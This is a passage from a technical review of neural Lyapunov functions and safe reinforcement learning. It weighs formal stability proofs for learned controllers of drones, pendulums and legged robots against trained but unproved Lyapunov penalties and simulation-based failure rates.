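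More than a million simulated paths from inside the level set all returned to the target. By the formula used for the drone flights, at most about three in a million starts would fail, provided the simulated starts are representative. A path can return even if $V$ rises for a while, so the policy may well be stable throughout the region, but this function cannot prove it. Similarly, for the cart in the same study, all simulated paths returned in every run after the first training stage alone, yet no run passed verification.

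It is not clear from later work whether anyone has verified this system. Wei and colleagues stop at eight states and call higher dimensions a fundamental challenge. *LLM2Cert* includes a drone in three dimensions among its tasks, but it looks for a region that the drone never leaves, which does not imply that the drone returns to its target. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) says that exact verification of neural Lyapunov functions has reached systems of six to twelve states, but it cites five earlier works together without giving the number of states for each. One of these, from 2021, verified systems whose dynamics were a neural network, which is easier than verifying the physical equations. This may explain why the 2025 study says that no earlier method had produced a region for its twelve-state drone.

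### A proof about a model

Most of these proofs assume that the equations of motion are exactly right, so they don't cover a machine with more friction or a heavier load than the equations allow for.

Wei and colleagues allow for a limited error. If the real motion is $\dot x=f(x)+d$ and the error $d$ is never larger than $\epsilon(x)$, the decrease condition becomes

$$\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x)+\|\nabla V(x)\|\,\epsilon(x)<0 .$$

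For $\dot x=-x+x^3$ with $V=\tfrac12x^2$ and an error of up to 0.1 in $\dot x$, $V$ is guaranteed to decrease only where $|x|$ is between about 0.10 and 0.95. The error therefore shrinks the certified region slightly at its outer edge, and the system is only guaranteed to come within about 0.10 of the target.

According to the paper, the method does not certify an unknown system, and its guarantee is exactly as strong as the error bound. A GP could supply an $\epsilon(x)$ that holds with high probability, but the engineer would again need a limit on an RKHS norm, and no verifier can correct for an error in that limit.

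Hu and colleagues learn the dynamics from data, assuming that the engineer can list the terms that may appear in the equations, such as $x_1x_3$, but doesn't know their coefficients. They used 300 measurements for the Lorenz system and 50 for a magnet that levitates an iron ball. These measurements contained no noise, so the program could recover the coefficients exactly. The hard part is making the list complete. If it omits a friction term that the real machine has, the fitted equations are wrong, and dReal will still certify them.

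For noisy data, the same paper derives a stricter condition. The engineer supplies a limit on the total noise, and the Lyapunov function must decrease for every set of coefficients consistent with the data and this limit. The condition accounts for errors in the coefficients, but still not for a term missing from the model.

Some benchmarks replace the equations of motion with a neural network. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), one task is to verify a Lyapunov function for a drone moving in a vertical plane, with a small network as the model of its dynamics. The network avoids sines and cosines, which makes the task easier for many tools. A proof for the network applies to the drone only if the difference between the two is also bounded.

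### Splitting a large system into parts

With 100 points per axis, a grid for a twelve-state system has $10^{24}$ points. Splitting the system into four parts with three states each reduces the total to four million. An engineer can therefore try to prove stability for each part and then combine the proofs.

The difficulty is that the parts disturb each other. Suppose two parts have Lyapunov functions $V_1$ and $V_2$ that satisfy

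$$\dot V_1\le -V_1+aV_2,\qquad \dot V_2\le -V_2+bV_1 .$$

The positive numbers $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly each part disturbs the other. The whole system is stable if $ab<1$. With $a=b=0.5$, the sum $V_1+V_2$ falls at a rate of at least half its current value. With $a=b=1.2$, the argument proves nothing, even if the real machine is stable, because it assumes that each part always disturbs the other as badly as possible. A drone is a hard case because it moves sideways by tilting, which ties its position closely to its rotation. *SCORE* (2026) cites a 2024 conference paper that uses a vector of neural Lyapunov functions for systems made of connected parts.

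Engineers can also separate fast motion from slow motion. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) trains a controller to choose a drone's thrust and tilt, and assumes that a second, much faster controller produces the tilt immediately. The Lyapunov function then does not have to cover the drone's rotation, but the analysis ignores the time a real drone takes to tilt. The study also supports its region with a million simulated starts rather than a proof.

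The structure of the equations can help without any such assumption. A drone's position does not affect how it moves, so there is no need to divide the range of positions into small boxes. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) uses this kind of structure for a drone with ten states. It divides each region into 100 boxes, ten along each of two tilt angles, whereas ten along each of the ten states would have made ten billion.

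That proof establishes contraction, meaning that any two paths under the same controller move closer together in a suitable measure of distance. Contraction lets the drone follow a moving target as well as return to a fixed one. However, some simulated flights temporarily left the verified region, and the proof does not cover them while they are outside it.

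## What remains of the guarantee when the Lyapunov condition is trained but not proved?

The proofs by Wei and colleagues cover systems with up to eight state variables, whereas a simulated four-legged robot can have 32. Deep reinforcement learning can train policies for such robots, but only by dropping the requirement that a computer prove the Lyapunov condition at every state. The learner imposes the condition at the states it visits and relies on neural networks to generalise to the rest.

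### A budget for unsafe behaviour

The first of these methods limits a cost and does not try to prove stability. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from a constrained Markov decision process. In this model, the next state is random and depends only on the current state and action. Each step has a task cost $c$, which the policy should minimise, and a constraint cost $d$, which has a budget $d_0$:

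$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c(x_t,u_t)\Big]\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathcal D_\pi(x_0)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}d(x_t)\Big]\le d_0 .$$

Here $T$ is the trial length. For a pendulum, $d$ could be 1 at every step when the angle exceeds 15 degrees and 0 otherwise. A budget of 5 then allows five such steps per trial on average.

The budget applies to a whole trial, but a policy has to choose one action at a time. A function $L$, which is never negative and is zero at the end of the trial, translates the budget into a condition on single steps. With $x'$ for the next state, it requires

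$$d(x)+\mathbb E\big[L(x')\big]\le L(x),\qquad L(x_0)\le d_0 .$$

$L(x)$ is the part of the budget still available at $x$. It must cover the constraint cost of the current step and leave enough for the next state. Adding up the steps gives $\mathcal D_\pi(x_0)\le L(x_0)\le d_0$, so any policy that meets the condition at every state stays within the budget.

To construct $L$, the engineer needs a baseline policy that is already within the budget. $L(x)$ is the expected constraint cost of following the baseline from $x$, plus a small allowance $\varepsilon$ for every remaining step. Suppose the pendulum spends an average of 3 steps beyond 15 degrees under the baseline, and a trial lasts 100 steps. The unused budget of 2 gives an allowance of 0.02 per step, so $L(x_0)=3+100\cdot0.02=5$. A new policy is acceptable if, at every state, its expected $L$ at the next state exceeds the baseline's by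 at most 0.02. It then becomes the next baseline. Chow and colleagues prove that if the first policy is within the budget and the transition probabilities are known, every later policy is also within the budget and the task cost never rises.

This does not certify stability. A pendulum that swings between −10 and 10 degrees forever has no constraint cost, so $L$ can be zero throughout, although the pendulum never settles. The condition lets $L$ stay constant wherever $d$ is zero, whereas the decrease condition requires $L$ to fall at every state except the target. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* that the 2018 method does not address stability. The budget limits only the average constraint cost, so a policy can stay within it even if the pendulum falls in a few trials.

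Chow and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 625 positions, where a vehicle had to reach a destination while limiting how often it crossed obstacles. With known transition probabilities, their policy iteration stayed within the budget at every obstacle density. The usual alternative, the Lagrangian method, which adds the constraint cost to the task cost with an adjustable weight, exceeded the budget when there were many obstacles. In a harder test, neural networks started from random policies and had to learn without knowing the transition probabilities, so the theorem's premises no longer held. Once the Lyapunov learners had found a safe policy, their later policies remained safe.

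### Correcting the policy or its actions

Robots have continuous states and actions, so no computer can impose the Lyapunov condition at each state separately. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) propose two approximations in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*.

The first restricts each update of the policy's weights using a linear approximation of the condition, averaged over sampled trajectories. An update can therefore exceed the allowance at some states if it stays below it at others. This is the same restriction as in constrained policy optimisation, the earlier method whose constraints hold in expectation.

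The second approximation corrects every action before the robot carries it out. A neural network estimates how much constraint cost will follow an action, and $g(x)$ is the slope of this estimate at the baseline's action $\pi_B(x)$. If the new policy proposes $\pi_\theta(x)$, the robot carries out the nearest action that respects the allowance:

$$u=\pi_\theta(x)-\lambda\,g(x),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\max\big(0,\ g(x)^{\top}(\pi_\theta(x)-\pi_B(x))-\varepsilon\big)}{g(x)^{\top}g(x)} .$$

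The printed formula adds the correction instead of subtracting it, which would make the violation worse. Suppose the baseline's torque is 0.2, each extra unit of torque adds 0.5 to the expected constraint cost, and the allowance is 0.02, so the torque may rise to 0.24. If the policy proposes 0.5, $\lambda$ is 0.52 and subtracting the correction of 0.26 brings the torque back to 0.24. The calculation is exact, but the slope of 0.5 comes from a trained network and may be wrong.

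The simulated tasks used a point mass with 9 states, a two-legged runner with 18 and a four-legged robot with 32. The baselines were two standard algorithms without constraints, their Lagrangian versions, and a close relative of constrained policy optimisation. The constraint budgets were generous, since the runner could break its speed limit in 50 of 200 steps. The unconstrained algorithms exceeded the budgets, and the Lagrangian versions tended to stay near them. The Lyapunov methods quickly brought the constraint cost below the budget, which suggests that some early policies exceeded it. For policies that exceed the budget, Chow and colleagues also provide an update that ignores the task and only lowers the constraint cost.

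In a harder navigation task, the robot received 68 inputs, including 64 distance readings, and had to keep the force of its collisions below a limit. In simulation, every method ended training above the limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors, randomness and perhaps too strict a limit. They then ran a policy with corrected actions on a real robot in an office, where it completed 60 runs and avoided obstacles and people. This result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 5 per cent.

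### Penalising a Lyapunov function that rises

Other methods do aim at stability. Most are actor-critic methods, in which one network is the policy and others estimate how good its actions are. *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics* (Chang and Gao, 2021) adds a network for the Lyapunov function $V$. The method has no equations of motion, so it measures the change in $V$ between consecutive observed states. The loss penalises negative values of $V$, increases in $V$, and a nonzero value at the target.

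The policy update uses the advantage $A$, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action. Chang and Gao replace it with

$$A_\beta=(1-\beta)\,A+\beta\min\Big(0,\,-\frac{V(x_{t+1})-V(x_t)}{\Delta t}\Big),$$

where $\beta$ is now the weight of the penalty and $\Delta t$ is the time between the two states. With $\beta=0.5$, an action with an advantage of 2 that raises $V$ at a rate of 3 scores −0.5, so the policy will choose it less often. If the advantage is 8, the same rise gives a score of 2.5 and the policy will choose the action more often. A large enough reward can therefore outweigh the penalty.

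Several papers change how the penalty works. *A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* (2023) adjusts the penalty's weight automatically with a Lagrange multiplier. *Lyapunov-based reinforcement learning for distributed control with stability guarantee* (2024) uses each subsystem's expected future cost as its Lyapunov function and estimates it from a single sampled action. *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* (2025) penalises only violations of the decrease condition because, according to the paper, the weights are very hard to tune when every Lyapunov condition is turned into a penalty.

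A candidate Lyapunov function can have zero loss and still provide no evidence of stability. For example, a function that is zero everywhere has no penalty under Chang and Gao's loss, because it is never negative and never rises. *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (Gill and Constantiescu, 2025) rules this function out by requiring a minimum rate of decrease. The method can also reuse data from earlier policies, so it needs fewer trials.

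Gill and Constantiescu tested their method on a simulated pendulum with a weak motor. After training, the learned Lyapunov function still rose at some states along the simulated paths, but at fewer states than the functions learned by two earlier methods. They then trained a drone with 13 state variables to follow a path. It learned faster than with Chang and Gao's method and reached a similar reward. Gill and Constantiescu acknowledge that their algorithms lack theoretical support and that nobody has tested them on hardware.

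*Safe Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov Functions* (Zhang, 2024) learns the dynamics with five neural networks and plans a few steps ahead. A Lyapunov network $V$ estimates the cost that remains after the last planned step. Its form ensures that $V$ is positive away from the target, but the decrease condition is only a term in the loss. Zhang describes the stability guarantees as provable, but the theory assumes that the trained network is a Lyapunov function and that the model error is bounded, and the experiments prove neither. On four simulated navigation tasks with four states each, the method completed more tasks and broke fewer constraints than the same planner without a Lyapunov function.

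### How much the penalty helps

*MSACL* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest recent comparison. Its algorithm uses sequences of up to 20 steps, because a single step gives little information about where the system is heading. $V$ should fall by 15 per cent per step, so after $k$ steps it should be at most $0.85^k$ times its starting value. If the state did not approach the target fast enough during a sequence, the loss penalises $V$ for falling at that rate, so that $V$ does not overstate progress.

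The table gives the percentage of 100 starting states from which the system came within 0.01 of its target. SAC and PPO are standard algorithms without a Lyapunov function. LAC, from 2020, uses expected future cost as its Lyapunov function, and POLYC is Chang and Gao's method.

| Simulated task | MSACL | LAC | POLYC | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator (2 states) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
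| Pendulum (2 states) | 98 | 78 | 69 | 74 | 0 |
| Ducted fan | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 94 |
| Two-link robot arm | 100 | 100 | 60 | 67 | 48 |
| Car following a path | 99 | 17 | 90 | 85 | 85 |
| Drone following a path | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MSACL did at least as well as every other method on each task, but a Lyapunov penalty does not always help. On the car, LAC succeeded far less often than either standard algorithm. Sequence length mattered most for the drone, which never reached its target with 5-step sequences but always did with sequences of 15 or 20 steps.

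Each row uses the best of five training runs, so these figures favour all the algorithms. A score of 100 out of 100 is also compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent. The drone did not always stay at the target after reaching it. It first came within 0.01 after about 50 steps, but spent only about 620 of the remaining 950 steps that close. In Gill and Constantiescu's study, PPO and POLYC did learn to fly a drone along a path, so a score of zero may reflect the set-up as much as the algorithm.

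None of these methods restricts exploration to a certified region, so they learn partly from violations during training. In simulations by Han and colleagues, a training run with a pole on a cart ended and a new one began whenever the pole tilted by more than 20 degrees, which on a real machine would have meant a fall each time.

### Why 99.9 per cent of the states are not enough

A function $V$ can satisfy the decrease condition at almost every state in a level set that is not a region of attraction. Suppose the state is the distance from the target, $V$ equals this distance, and the level set contains the states from 0 to 1. Each step brings the system 0.001 closer, except between 0.500 and 0.501, where a joint sticks and the next state is 1.2. The decrease condition holds at 99.9 per cent of the states in the level set, but every path that starts above 0.501 has to pass through the interval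 where it fails, so half of all starts end up outside the level set.

A sample of 1,000 independently chosen states misses the band entirely with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or 37 per cent. Training on trajectories would expose this particular band quickly, because many paths cross it. However, a learner that samples its own trajectories collects little data at states its policy rarely visits, and a gust of wind or a worn part might take the machine to those states.

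*Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers* (2026) also trains on counterexamples, including states where the decrease condition nearly fails and states from which the next step leaves the region. Without final verification, some violations may still go unnoticed.

Some violations of the Lyapunov condition are harmless. Chang and Gao use a theorem on "almost Lyapunov" functions, which applies to systems without sudden jumps like the one in the example. It allows $V$ to rise in some regions if each connected region is small enough and $V$ falls fast enough everywhere else, because the system then passes through each region before $V$ can rise much. Paths that start slightly inside the outer level set stay within it and end up near an inner one.

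The size of each violating region matters, and with many states a region can be wide even if it fills a small share of the volume. A hypercube that fills 0.1 per cent of the space spans 3 per cent of each state's range when there are two states, and 56 per cent when there are twelve. To find the violating regions, Chang and Gao check a grid whose spacing depends on a Lipschitz constant, so the number of grid points again grows exponentially with the number of states. Gill and Constantiescu suggest the same theorem for certifying their pendulum but do not check its conditions.

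### Can a finite number of runs prove stability?

Han and colleagues try to replace the check at every state with a single average. They record $M$ runs of $T$ steps and measure the distance from the target by $c(x)=\min(\|x\|^2,\bar c)$, where $\bar c$ is a chosen upper limit. The Lyapunov function satisfies $V(x)\le a\,c(x)$ for some constant $a$. Their theorem promises stability with a probability that approaches 1 as $M$ grows, provided that

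$$\frac1{MT}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V(x_{t+1,m})-V(x_{t,m})+b\,c(x_{t,m})\big]\le-\varepsilon,\qquad T^{\,1-\eta}\ge\frac{(a+b)\,\bar c}{\varepsilon}.$$

The constant $b$ is positive, and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the distribution of states settles down.

These two conditions can never hold together, so the theorem as printed guarantees nothing for any data set. Within each run, the changes in $V$ add up to its final value minus its first. Since $V$ cannot fall below zero, its average fall per step, and therefore $\varepsilon$, is at most $a\bar c/T$. But the second condition requires $\varepsilon$ to be at least $(a+b)\bar c/T^{1-\eta}$, which is always larger. With the paper's values of $T=250$, $\bar c=1000$ and $b=0.005$, and assuming $a=1$ and $\eta=0.5$, the average fall can be at most 4 but would have to be at least about 64. The ratio between these two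 bounds grows as runs get longer.

The algorithm may still be useful. In simulation, it balanced a pole on a cart, a system with four states, from several starting positions. The baseline, the classic algorithm REINFORCE, left the cart away from its target and the pole oscillating.

### When fewer failures are worth more than a proof

Engineers who use sampled penalties can reply that no proof is available for their machines. A certificate for an eight-state arm does not help someone who has to control a 32-state robot. Their alternative to an unproved Lyapunov penalty is usually a policy trained without one. In the car task, MSACL failed 1 time in 100, compared with 15 for SAC. A proof also covers only a model of the machine, and engineers can test the machine itself.

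This argument is convincing when training happens in simulation and a later failure does little harm, for example when a warehouse robot stops short of its shelf and tries again. It also works when a separate safeguard, such as a fence or an emergency stop, prevents serious damage. The engineer can then freeze the trained policy, count its failures under realistic conditions and decide whether the rate is acceptable.

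A Lyapunov condition that is trained but not proved does not justify learning directly on a machine that one bad action could destroy, because the learner may have to visit a state to discover that $V$ rises there. It is also weak assurance when a single failure could kill someone. To support a failure rate below one in a million, an engineer would need about three million independent runs without a failure, and would have to start again after changing the policy.
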